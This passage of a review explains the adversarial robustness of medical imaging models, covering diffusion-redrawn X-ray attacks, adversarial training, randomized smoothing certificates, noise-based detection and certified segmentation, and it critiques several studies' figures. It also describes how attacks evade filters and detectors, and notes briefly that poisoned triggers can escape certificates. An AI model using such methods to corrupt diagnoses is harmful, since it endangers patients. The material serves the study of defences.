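4. Compute the loss on the altered X-rays, using the original labels.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss, then take the next batch.

The attack has to start over in each round because every parameter update alters which changes to the image fool the model. With seven attack steps, training takes roughly eight times the usual computation.

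In the simple made-up risk score from earlier, the attacker could shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so adversarial training penalizes every weight. Roughly, a pixel keeps its weight only if its average brightness differs between diseased and healthy patients by more than 2ε. The model stops using fainter clues, even real ones.

Mądry and colleagues trained networks that correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a robust model's boundary can be much more complicated than an ordinary model's, since it has to stay some distance from every training image. "Smoother" therefore means that the output changes more slowly near each scan, though the boundary itself may have more bends.

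### X-rays redrawn by a diffusion model

Most adversarial training assumes that the attacker changes each pixel slightly. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that redraws the whole X-ray instead. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that adds noise to a picture and then removes it, guided by a text prompt. The attack adjusts the prompt's encoding until the redrawn X-ray misleads the diagnostic model. The attack is white-box because it requires the diagnostic model's gradients.

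The team attacked three common networks (DenseNet, ResNet and EfficientNet) on two tasks: detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and checking for 15 labels at once. They do not name the dataset or say how many X-rays they used. On the 15-label task, the attack cut the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.488 for DenseNet, from 0.781 to 0.453 for ResNet and from 0.799 to 0.444 for EfficientNet. In one case the model's prediction changed from fluid around the lung to emphysema, and the model also predicted disease in three X-rays labelled normal.

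They then tried two image filters and adversarial training. The table gives the AUROC under each attack. The undefended figures match those for EfficientNet on the 15-label task.

| Defence | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
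| Training with 50% adversarial images | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
| Training with 75% adversarial images | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

The best AUROC against the diffusion attack was 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adversarial training recovered about a quarter of the AUROC lost to the attack, JPEG compression 6%, and Gaussian smoothing 4%.

Even 0.536 may overstate how well the retrained model withstands attack. Pal and colleagues appear to have made the adversarial images once, rather than in every round of training, and added them to the training set. They do not say whether they tested the retrained model on new adversarial images or on ones made for the original model. If they used the old ones, an attacker who targeted the retrained model could probably do more damage. They also give no AUROC for the retrained model on untouched X-rays, so the defence's effect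 on performance there is unknown.

The pixel attacks look weak as well. On the atelectasis task, projected gradient descent lowered ResNet's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas Finlayson and colleagues drove AUROC to zero on their chest X-rays. The article does not give the perturbation budgets. Its finding that the diffusion attack is the strongest of the four therefore needs to be tested against properly tuned pixel attacks.

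The team asked a clinician to compare the images to check whether redrawing had changed the visible disease. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but for only 73.8% of the images in the 15-label task, which is the task behind the defence results. If about a quarter of those redrawn X-rays look like a different diagnosis, their original labels no longer fit, and a model that changes its answer on them may be right. Even a perfect model would then score below 1 in the table. Pal and colleagues call the clinician's comparison an initial assessment and want several radiologists to repeat it.

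### Blurring and compressing the scan

Gaussian smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Both should weaken pixel attacks, which often brighten one pixel and darken the next. In the risk-score example, changes of 0.02 per pixel moved the score by 2. Suppose the hospital first replaces every pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it, and the patient's score without the attack stays at −1. Each pixel's change counts for only a ninth as much at its own position, and its neighbours' changes mostly cancel out. The attack then moves the score by only about 0.22, which is too little to change the diagnosis.

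An attacker who knows about the filter can choose changes that still add up after averaging. The same change of 0.02 per pixel then moves the score by about 0.55, and 0.037 per pixel is enough to flip the diagnosis, compared with 0.01 without the filter. Blurring therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. A filter strong enough to give more protection would also blur small signs of disease.

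Filters have even less to remove from redrawn X-rays, because the changes can be broad differences in shading and texture that survive averaging. But the filters did little against any of the four attacks. Compression was more useful in Medical Aegis, where it prepared images for a separate detector.

### Changes outside the allowed set

Adversarial training protects a model only against changes in the set S. Suppose S allows each pixel's brightness to change by at most 0.03, and someone shifts an X-ray sideways by one pixel. The diagnosis stays the same, but a pixel at the edge of a rib may jump from 0.4 to 0.6, almost seven times the limit. The shifted X-ray can contain thousands of such jumps, and the model was never trained on images like it. Raising the limit to 0.2 would not solve this, because an attacker could then erase a faint nodule, and training would teach the model to report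 a nodule that is no longer in the image.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence of this gap in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*. They raised the contrast of chest X-rays, as a different machine might, and found that models with ordinary adversarial training were sensitive to the change, as were models with no defence. Developers can add the new kind of change to the training. Pal and colleagues seem to have done so with redrawn X-rays, but their model still did worse on those than on pixel attacks. *CoRPA* (2025) redraws X-rays in another way, by altering the clinical findings in a radiology report and generating an X-ray from the new text.

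### Better results on mammograms and X-rays

Other medical studies report much better results, all against pixel attacks. In *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024) trained a network on equal parts clean and attacked images to tell malignant mammograms from benign or normal ones. They also added a term to the objective that rewards a strong relationship between the diagnosis and the network's features, the patterns it detects in its last layers.

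In *DGHFA*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues trained a small network with help from a large one that had already learned from medical images and text. They also call this distillation, but it has little in common with the temperature trick, since the small network also trains on attacked images. The table gives each result on clean images, then under attack. The attack on Xiao's images is AutoAttack, a set of strong automated attacks.

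| Images | Measure | Ordinary training | Plain adversarial training | The team's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, one institution (Hao) | AUROC | 0.692 / 0.588 | 0.617 / 0.569 | 0.693 / 0.678 |
| Mammograms, Chinese database (Hao) | AUROC | 0.649 / 0.415 | 0.455 / 0.437 | 0.688 / 0.673 |
| Chest X-rays (Xiao) | Accuracy | 78.2% / 29.5% | 70.2% / 46.7% | 85.4% / 68.4% |
| Tissue slides (Xiao) | Accuracy | 92.7% / 44.5% | 75.8% / 62.7% | 95.8% / 86.3% |

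Plain adversarial training lowered clean performance in every row, by 8 points on the X-rays and 17 on the tissue slides. Both teams' own methods avoided this loss. But Hao and colleagues tested with changes of at most 0.0001 per pixel, a hundredth of the limit they had used in training. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is less than half a grey level even in a file with 4,096 levels, so saving the attacked mammogram could erase the attack. They chose the small limit to keep the changes invisible, but Finlayson and colleagues' changes of 0.02 were also invisible. The mammogram results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform against a determined attacker.

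Xiao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, which is a far more serious test. But their undefended X-ray model still got 29.5% right, while Finlayson's undefended models got nothing right at 0.02. Xiao's attacks may have been weaker than they could have been, in which case 68.4% is too high as well. A fairer comparison for clean accuracy is the large network itself, which reached 89.5% on the X-rays after further training on them. The robust model's clean accuracy was about four points lower.

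The mammogram team also found that adversarial training can appear to work far better than it does. Carey, in *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks*, reports that the team trained a model on fake-looking cancers and fake-looking normal tissue from an image generator. Its AUROC was 0.999 on attacked mammograms but 0.412 on clean ones, because the generator had left marks that revealed the correct label and the model had learned to use them. After the team removed this leak, the AUROC was 0.637 on attacked mammograms and 0.630 on clean ones, compared with 0.461 and 0.668 for ordinary training. Paul's lung nodule ensemble may have benefited from the same kind of leak.

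Martínez-Martínez and colleagues combined adversarial training with changes in contrast, and added a penalty when the model gave different probabilities for the clean, altered-contrast and attacked versions of an image. This did not reduce accuracy on clean chest X-rays or mammograms, but reduced it slightly on clean lung ultrasound images. Plain adversarial training was still 3 to 5 points better against strong attacks on the X-rays, but it didn't protect against changes in contrast. On ultrasound, the combined method stayed above 70% accuracy under the strongest attack tested.

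### Whether the loss of accuracy is inherent

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) split a model's error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean images the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push across. If a model misreads 10 of 100 X-rays and an attacker can make it misread another 15, its accuracy under attack (robust accuracy) is 75%. Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose how much natural error to accept in return for less boundary error.

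*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the strongest argument that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In medical terms, its example is a disease with one clear sign that points to the right diagnosis in 95% of patients, plus thousands of faint cues. With 10,000 cues, each might average +0.03 in diseased patients and −0.03 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of about 1. A single cue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right diagnosis 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each cue by 0.06 reverses that average, and a model that relies on it is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift barely affects the clear sign, which has a value of +1 or −1.

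No model can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy here. Out of 1,000 patients, the clear sign points to the wrong diagnosis for 50. A model with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must follow the faint cues in at least 40 of those 50 cases. The attacker can reverse the faint cues of the other 950 patients, which makes them look just like patients with the opposite diagnosis and a misleading sign. The model will follow the cues in at least four-fifths of these cases too, and be wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A model that uses only the clear sign has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the disease itself rather than from how the model learns.

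The proof shows that such tasks can exist, but not that reading X-rays is one of them. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) provides a useful check, with four networks of different sizes trained on the same chest X-rays.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
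|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 97.4% | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.5% | 88.3% | 74.1% |
| ResNet-32 | 97.4% | 84.9% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 89.9% | 61.1% |

The smallest network lost 3.4 points and the third lost 12.5. An inherent loss would affect all four networks, so at most about 3.4 points can be inherent at this level of robustness. The rest must come from the networks or the training. On retinal scans, the losses ranged from about 7 to 32 points, and the largest network did best.

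The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it can raise clean accuracy when there are few examples, because the attacked images act as extra training data, but that it lowers accuracy once the dataset is large enough. Medical datasets are often small, which may be part of the reason why Hao's method didn't reduce clean accuracy. If so, accuracy could fall later, when the hospital collects more scans.

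### What a few points mean for screening

Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 women, 500 of whom have breast cancer, with a model that is right for 90% of women with cancer and 90% of women without. It finds 450 cancers and recalls 9,950 healthy women for further tests. If adversarial training lowers both rates to 85%, the model misses 25 more cancers and recalls 4,975 more healthy women. The hospital could lower the model's cutoff to find those 25 cancers, but it would then recall even more healthy women.

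This loss occurs every year, whether or not anyone attacks. Suppose an attacker can hide any cancer from the ordinary model, while the robust model still finds 60% of the cancers on altered scans. The robust model then finds more cancers overall only if the attacker alters at least 39 of the 500 cancer scans, or nearly 8%. No one is known to have attacked a clinical model in this way. The tradeoff is different for a model that approves insurance claims, because the people who submit the scans may profit from altering them, and a false alarm leads to a second review instead of a biopsy.

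## Voting over noisy copies of a medical image

An adversarially trained model can withstand every attack its developers try and still fail against a better one. In randomized smoothing, the model classifies many noisy copies of a scan and the most common answer wins. A proof guarantees that no change to the scan smaller than a certified radius can alter that answer. This radius is usually far smaller than the changes made by the attacks researchers use to test other defences.

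### The procedure

Call the ordinary model f and the scan x. The noise ε changes every pixel independently, by an amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the diagnosis that f is most likely to give for a noisy copy:

g(x) = the diagnosis c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c).

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates them by sampling. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced the version that most later systems follow:

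1. Make a small batch of noisy copies, run the model on them, and note the most common answer.
2. Make a larger, fresh batch and count how many copies get that answer.
3. Use the count to compute p, a lower bound on the answer's true probability. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is too high for at most one scan in 1,000 on average.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the answer and its certified radius. Otherwise abstain, and send the scan to a person.

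The second batch has to be fresh because reusing the first would make an answer that won partly by luck look more probable than it is.

The classifier abstains when the vote is close. At 99.9% confidence, it returns an answer only if that answer gets at least 66 votes out of 100, or about 5,155 out of 10,000. If the model gives "pneumonia" for 52% of the noisy copies, 10,000 copies are normally enough to return that answer, but 100 are not.

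### A worked radius

When p is above 1/2, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and about 9,090 of 10,000 copies come out as pneumonia. Then p is 0.90, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, and R is 0.32. The formula treats all the other diagnoses as one rival. With a separate upper bound q on the runner-up's probability, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

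R is an L2 distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. In a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change spread evenly over every pixel has an L2 size 224 times the change per pixel. An attacker who spreads a change of 0.32, the certified radius, evenly can therefore alter each pixel by only 0.0014, or about 0.36 of one grey level in an image with 256 levels. A common attack budget allows each pixel to change by 8/255, or eight grey levels. Changing every pixel by that much gives an L2 change of about 7, which is 22 times the certified radius. The attacks by Finlayson and colleagues, at 0.02 per pixel, come to about 4.5.

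An attacker who changes only part of the image also soon exceeds the limit. The radius of 0.32 covers a change of eight grey levels to each of about 100 pixels, the area of a 10-by-10 square.

### Why the guarantee holds

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the scan. If an attacker adds a change δ to the scan, the whole cloud moves by δ. When δ is small, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the votes cannot change much.

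To turn this into a proof, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible model. Among all models that call 90% of the original cloud pneumonia, they asked which one would call the smallest share of the moved cloud pneumonia. The answer is a model with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, placed so that the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards it. To leave 90% of the original cloud on the pneumonia side, this boundary has to be 1.28σ from the scan. After a move of length d, the share still on that side is

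Φ(1.28 − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With σ at 0.25, a change of 0.2 cuts the pneumonia share from 90% to 68%, and a change of 0.32 cuts it to exactly half. Below 0.32, pneumonia wins even for the worst model, so it wins for the real one too.

The proof holds for any f, so developers can use it with a small network, a chat model or, pixel by pixel, a model that outlines organs. The radius is also the largest that can be proved from the votes alone, because for any larger radius, some model would produce the same votes and still change its answer.

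The made-up risk score from earlier, which multiplies 10,000 pixels by weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and gives a healthy patient −1, provides a check on the radius. With σ at 0.5, the noisy scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so 97.7% of copies stay below zero. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 2 = 1. This matches the size of the change that brings the score to zero, 0.01 on each of the 10,000 pixels. Smoothing does not make this model harder to attack, because its boundary is already flat, but it does change the answers of networks whose boundary bends sharply around a scan.

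### How the number of copies limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote does not prove the true probability is 100%. If all 100 copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is the p for which p¹⁰⁰ = 0.001, or 0.933. The radius can then be at most 1.5σ, however stable the model is.

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound p | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.38 |
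| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 0.95 |

Using 1,000 times as many copies makes the largest certifiable radius only about 2.5 times as big, so the only practical way to make it much larger is to add more noise. To cover a change of 8/255 on every pixel with 10,000 copies, the noise would need a standard deviation (σ) of at least 2.2, more than twice the range from black to white.

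### What the noise hides

Cohen and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses with stronger noise on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Radius | Best σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
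| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Small medical findings make the problem worse. Suppose a faint nodule covers 10 by 10 pixels and is 0.05 brighter than its surroundings. Averaging over those 100 pixels reduces noise with σ = 0.25 to 0.025, so the nodule still stands out by two standard deviations. With σ = 1, it stands out by only half a standard deviation and is practically invisible.

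The nodule also limits how large the certified radius can be for a model that classifies the scan correctly with and without it, however the model is trained. Erasing the nodule is an L2 change of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. The model's certified radii on the two scans cannot add up to more than 0.5, because otherwise some image between them would need both answers. A model with a certified radius of 2 on this scan would give the same answer with the nodule erased.

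Within these limits, newer methods get more certified accuracy from the same noise. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, add randomness inside the network and restrict how fast its output can change as its input changes. They report certified accuracy up to 7.3 points above earlier methods on a large public set of chest X-rays. Their comparison with plain smoothing needs care because, with σ at 0.25, it puts plain smoothing at 0% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, where Cohen's group measured 49% with the same σ. Their own guarantee also relies on the claim that a stack of blocks, each of which can at most double a change, can itself at most double it, although in general two such blocks could quadruple it.

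### MedRDF: a vote with a score but no radius

Hospitals often cannot retrain a model they have bought, and an ordinary model may fail on noisy scans. *MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) therefore uses a simple filter to remove most of the noise from each of 10,000 noisy copies before the model classifies it. The system then takes a vote over the predictions. Without the filter, Gaussian noise reduced one network's accuracy on chest X-rays from 94.4% to 28.8%, worse than guessing among three diagnoses.

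They tested the defence on X-rays showing COVID-19, viral pneumonia or neither, and on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The table compares adversarial training with the version they favoured, which turns random pixels black or white and then applies a median filter. The attack was projected gradient descent with 100 steps and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Images | Network alone, clean / attacked | Adversarial training, clean / attacked | MedRDF, clean / attacked |
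|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 94.4% / 0% | 95.2% / 65.0% | 91.2% / 89.6% |
| Skin lesions | 74.1% / 0% | 71.7% / 55.1% | 69.0% / 64.1% |

In their comparison of defences, Xu and colleagues list MedRDF's clean accuracy on the X-rays as 95.6%. That figure is for a version with a different filter, and that version was right only 54% of the time under this attack.

The reported accuracy under attack is probably too high as well. In one experiment with strong noise, accuracy rose from 50% on clean X-rays to 73% on attacked ones, and it kept rising as the attack got stronger. An attack aimed at the whole system would not raise its accuracy, but the team had designed the attacked images to fool the plain network, without the noise, filter and vote. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many noisy, filtered copies, and Dhar and colleagues note that such attacks have often beaten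 randomized defences that lack a proof.

MedRDF also gives doctors a confidence score, the Robust Metric:

RM = K × (votes for the top answer − votes for the runner-up) / number of copies,

where K is the number of possible diagnoses. If 10,000 copies split 8,000 to 1,500 to 500 among three diagnoses, RM is 3 × 6,500/10,000 = 1.95. The team suggests that doctors accept answers with an RM of 1 or more and re-examine the rest. In a test on clean X-rays the system was wrong on 8.6%, and the score flagged most of these errors, leaving 1.4% of X-rays with a wrong answer and a high score.

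The score is useful for sorting cases, but it does not prove robustness. The paper's one formal guarantee is that repeating the vote on the same scan with new noise would rarely change the answer. It does not cover a changed scan. With Gaussian noise, the votes could be converted into a certified radius, because the filter and the network together count as one model f. But an RM of 1 with σ at 0.1 would guarantee a radius of only about 0.04, or a twentieth of a grey level per pixel, while the attacks in the table changed pixels by up to eight grey levels. The Gaussian theorem does not apply to the black and white noise the team preferred.

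On the X-rays, a vote took 0.1 seconds with 100 copies, 3.8 seconds with 10,000 and 87.6 seconds with 100,000. Clean accuracy was between 91.2% and 91.4% throughout. Thousands of copies are needed only for a proof, so a hospital that only wants a more stable answer could use 100.

### PromptSmooth: teaching a model to read noisy scans

A vision-language model turns images and sentences into lists of numbers so that it can compare them. To classify a tissue slide, it picks the closest match among sentences such as "an image patch of tumor". In *PromptSmooth* (2024), Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues adapted three medical models of this kind to noise by replacing the words around each diagnosis with adjustable numbers, called learned prompts. They left the rest of each model unchanged.

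Two methods train the prompts, and the full system uses both. The few-shot method trains them once, on noisy copies of 16 labelled images per class. The zero-shot method adjusts them separately for each scan, without labels, by making the model more confident about 100 noisy copies of it. The table shows certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets, on 500 test images per dataset. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence. Diffusion smoothing, included for comparison, uses an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before the model classifies it.

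| Images | Radius | Diffusion smoothing | Few-shot prompts | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue, nine types | 0.1 | 57.0% (58.0%) | 78.2% (81.2%) | 81.8% (82.0%) |
| Colon tissue, nine types | 0.5 | 41.0% (53.0%) | 52.2% (75.6%) | 74.8% (76.6%) |
| Colon tissue, nine types | 1.5 | 16.0% (53.0%) | 17.6% (50.4%) | 45.6% (54.0%) |
| COVID-19 X-rays, two classes | 0.25 | 22.0% (44.0%) | 48.8% (52.0%) | 68.4% (69.4%) |
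| COVID-19 X-rays, two classes | 0.75 | 1.0% (44.0%) | 42.8% (52.0%) | 52.6% (53.0%) |
| Pneumonia X-rays, three classes | 0.75 | 1.0% (44.0%) | 23.6% (34.0%) | 32.0% (34.6%) |

The theorem does not support the full system's figures, although they look best. It compares the votes on noisy copies of the original and altered scans, and assumes that the same model f classifies both sets. The zero-shot method adjusts the prompts to each scan, so a slightly different model would classify an altered scan. The adjustment also makes the model more confident in the answer it already tends to give, which raises p and therefore the calculated radius. To satisfy the theorem, the system would have to adjust the prompts separately for every noisy copy, 10,000 times per scan.

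The few-shot figures do not have this problem, because those prompts stay fixed. In the few-shot tests, about half of the colon images had a correct answer guaranteed up to a radius of 0.5, and fewer than a fifth had one up to 1.5. Hussein and colleagues chose the best of four noise levels for each radius, whereas a hospital would have to use one level for all radii and accept the clean accuracy that comes with it.

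On the X-rays, most of the clean accuracies are close to guessing, which is 50% with two classes and 33% with three. A high certified accuracy means little in those cases, because a model that labels every X-ray normal never changes its answer, and its certified accuracy equals the share of normal X-rays. The unadapted model apparently did something similar on colon tissue under strong noise. Its clean and certified accuracy were both 11.0% at every radius from 1.0 to 1.5, about what a model would score by always predicting the same tissue type out of nine.

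PromptSmooth took 40 seconds to learn its prompts and 1.9 seconds to produce each certificate on one data-centre graphics processor. Diffusion smoothing needed no training but took 4 minutes 40 seconds per image.

### Models that answer questions about scans

Smoothing takes much more computation when the model writes out its reasoning. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions about eight kinds of medical image, including CT, MRI and retinal photographs. They combined adversarial training with reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning, and described a smoothing step in which the model answers the same question about many noisy copies of the image.

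Under projected gradient descent, accuracy fell from about 95% to 25% for an ordinary fine-tuned version, but only from 91.47% to 84.45% for the version by Pramana and colleagues. These results cover one type of attack, and the paper reports no certified accuracy. It gives the formula for the radius but no radii, and acknowledges that certifying large models still takes too much computation for realistic medical workloads. The results are therefore evidence for adversarial training, not for smoothing.

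In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how long a general-purpose model took to answer by voting over noisy copies, using four data-centre processors. It took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take over six minutes, and a hospital using that many copies for each of 100,000 scans a year would need more than one such machine running day and night. The average radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000.

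The method also handles free-text answers, which seldom match word for word. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, and each answer counts as a vote for its group. If there are only two possible meanings and the second model's mistakes are random, the certificate remains valid as long as that model is wrong less than half the time. The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the question.

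A faster calculation may make certificates more practical. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the noisy copies with a formula and reports cutting the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten. The tests used everyday photographs.

### Certifying the confidence as well

An attack can do harm by changing a model's confidence without changing its diagnosis. If the model's confidence in a pneumonia diagnosis drops from 95% to 55%, a doctor may order a different test. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended the smoothing proof to the average confidence score. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) address calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 85% of the scans it labels with 85% confidence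 are labeled correctly.

CalCErt sorts scans into bins by confidence. For each bin, it limits the gap between average confidence and accuracy under any change of L2 size up to R:

gap under attack ≤ gap on clean scans + sampling error + L × R,

where L is the fastest rate at which confidence changes for any scan in the bin. Suppose 500 scans in the bin from 80% to 90% have an average confidence of 85%, and 80% of them are right. The clean gap is 0.05, and the sampling error at 95% confidence is 0.06. If L is 1 and R is 0.1, the limit is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.21.

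Fillioux and colleagues tested this on 11 sets of medical images with R = 0.1. When the test images resembled those used to set the limits, the limits held in 90% to 99% of bins, compared with fewer than half for two simpler methods. They held less often on three sets of organ scans where the test images differed from those used to set the limits. The limits were loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the measured gap. A limit of 0.5 would allow scans labelled with 85% confidence to be right only 35% of the time.

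CalCErt estimates L from the gradient at the original scan, but the confidence may change faster a short distance away. Despite its name, it therefore does not provide a certificate in the sense of the smoothing theorem. For the earlier model that rounded every pixel, the gradient is zero, so L would be zero too, and the CalCErt result would wrongly imply that no attack could affect the confidence.

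### Noise as an alarm

Noise can also help detect an attack. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) compares the model's output before and after adding a little noise. Noise should barely shift the output for an untouched scan, but it may disrupt an adversarial change and move the output back towards the original diagnosis. The method adds noise eight times, takes the median shift, and flags the scan if that median exceeds twice the standard deviation found on clean scans.

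The tests covered three networks on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with four attacks. On average, the method detected 94.8% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean ones. These averages exclude images the model misclassified and attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. For one network on chest X-rays, detection over the whole test set was 86.1%, though missing a failed attack does little harm.

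The attacks were unusually easy to detect because the iterative ones stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped. Such an image lies just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. An attacker who continued past that point could make the wrong diagnosis as stable as a correct one. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that it is difficult to design an attack that survives noise, but they did not try the usual method of averaging the gradient.

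False alarms would also outnumber correct ones. If a hospital reads 100,000 scans a year and someone alters 50 of them, there would be about 47 correct alarms and 3,000 false ones at the average rates.

### Changes and errors outside the certificate

If an attacker altered the scan before it reached the hospital, the certificate still guarantees that the untouched scan would have received the same answer, provided the change was smaller than the radius. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, noting that smoothing covers changes added to the pixels and that ordinary differences between scans can be very large in L2 distance. Brightening a 224 by 224 X-ray by 0.01 everywhere is an L2 change of 2.24, seven times the radius in the worked example. The one-pixel sideways shift described earlier is a change of about 14 if it alters 5,000 pixels by 0.2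 each. Researchers have adapted smoothing to shifts and rotations, but each adaptation needs its own proof and covers only the kind of change it was designed for, so none would cover an X-ray redrawn by an image generator.

The theorem also does not protect against poisoned training data, because it takes the trained model as given. Adding a trigger smaller than the certified radius could not change a certified answer, but even a white square of 5 by 5 pixels on a black background has an L2 size of 5. If a patient's scan arrives with the trigger in it, the software may certify the attacker's chosen diagnosis, since nearly all the noisy copies contain the trigger too.

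The same can happen with ordinary mistakes. If a model has learned to miss early cancers in one group of patients, it may return "no cancer" for 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies, which gives a larger radius than the pneumonia case in the worked example. Researchers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels, but a doctor with a new patient sees only the answer and the radius.

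## Guaranteed outlines of lungs, hearts and collarbones

Many medical models draw outlines (segmentation) instead of naming a disease. A cardiologist may use an outline to measure a heart, and a radiotherapy team may use one to decide which tissue to irradiate. An attack on such a model can move an edge or erase a small structure without changing any diagnosis. Noisy voting can protect outlines too, because drawing one means classifying every pixel as lung, heart, collarbone or background.

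Researchers usually score an outline with the Dice score, which is twice the number of pixels that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the sum of their pixel counts. A perfect outline scores 1. If a heart covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 1,200, of which 990 are correct, the score is 2 × 990 / 2,200 = 0.90.

### A quarter of a million votes at once

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) explain in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* that the procedure for a single diagnosis does not carry over directly to outlines. If a developer treated the whole outline as one answer, the outlines from two noisy copies of an image would match only if every pixel did, so hardly any outline would win a majority. If the developer instead certified each pixel separately and reported the smallest radius, a single unstable pixel on the edge of a lung would leave the whole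 image without a guarantee.

Running so many tests also produces errors by chance. A 512 by 512 X-ray has 262,144 pixels, so if each pixel's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, up to 262 could be wrong on an average X-ray. The simplest way to keep the chance of an error anywhere in the X-ray at 0.1% is to divide 0.001 by the number of pixels, which limits each pixel's chance of error to about 4 in a billion.

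Fischer and colleagues' method, SegCertify, deals with both problems. It labels a pixel only if it can show that the model would give that pixel the same label in more than a chosen share τ of all possible noisy copies of the image, and it abstains on the rest. By the smoothing theorem, every labelled pixel then has the same certified radius, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ). With τ at 75%, the radius is 0.67σ.

For one pixel, 89 votes out of 100 are enough to show that the true agreement exceeds 75%. With the simple correction for 262,144 pixels, 97 votes are required. SegCertify can instead use the slightly less strict Holm correction, which ranks the pixels by strength of evidence, tests the strongest against the strictest limit, and relaxes the limit a little after each success. Once nine-tenths of the pixels have passed, 96 votes are enough for the next one.

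Fischer and colleagues' proof guarantees only which label is ahead within the radius, although they state that a labelled pixel's output cannot change there. An attacker can still push the agreement below the threshold and make the system abstain. Suppose 99% of noisy copies call a pixel "heart" and σ is 0.25. A change just inside the radius could lower that to 95%, and the pixel would then fail a 97-vote test about three times in four. The attacker might therefore leave much of the heart blank, but could not turn it into lung.

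### Cleaning each copy before outlining it

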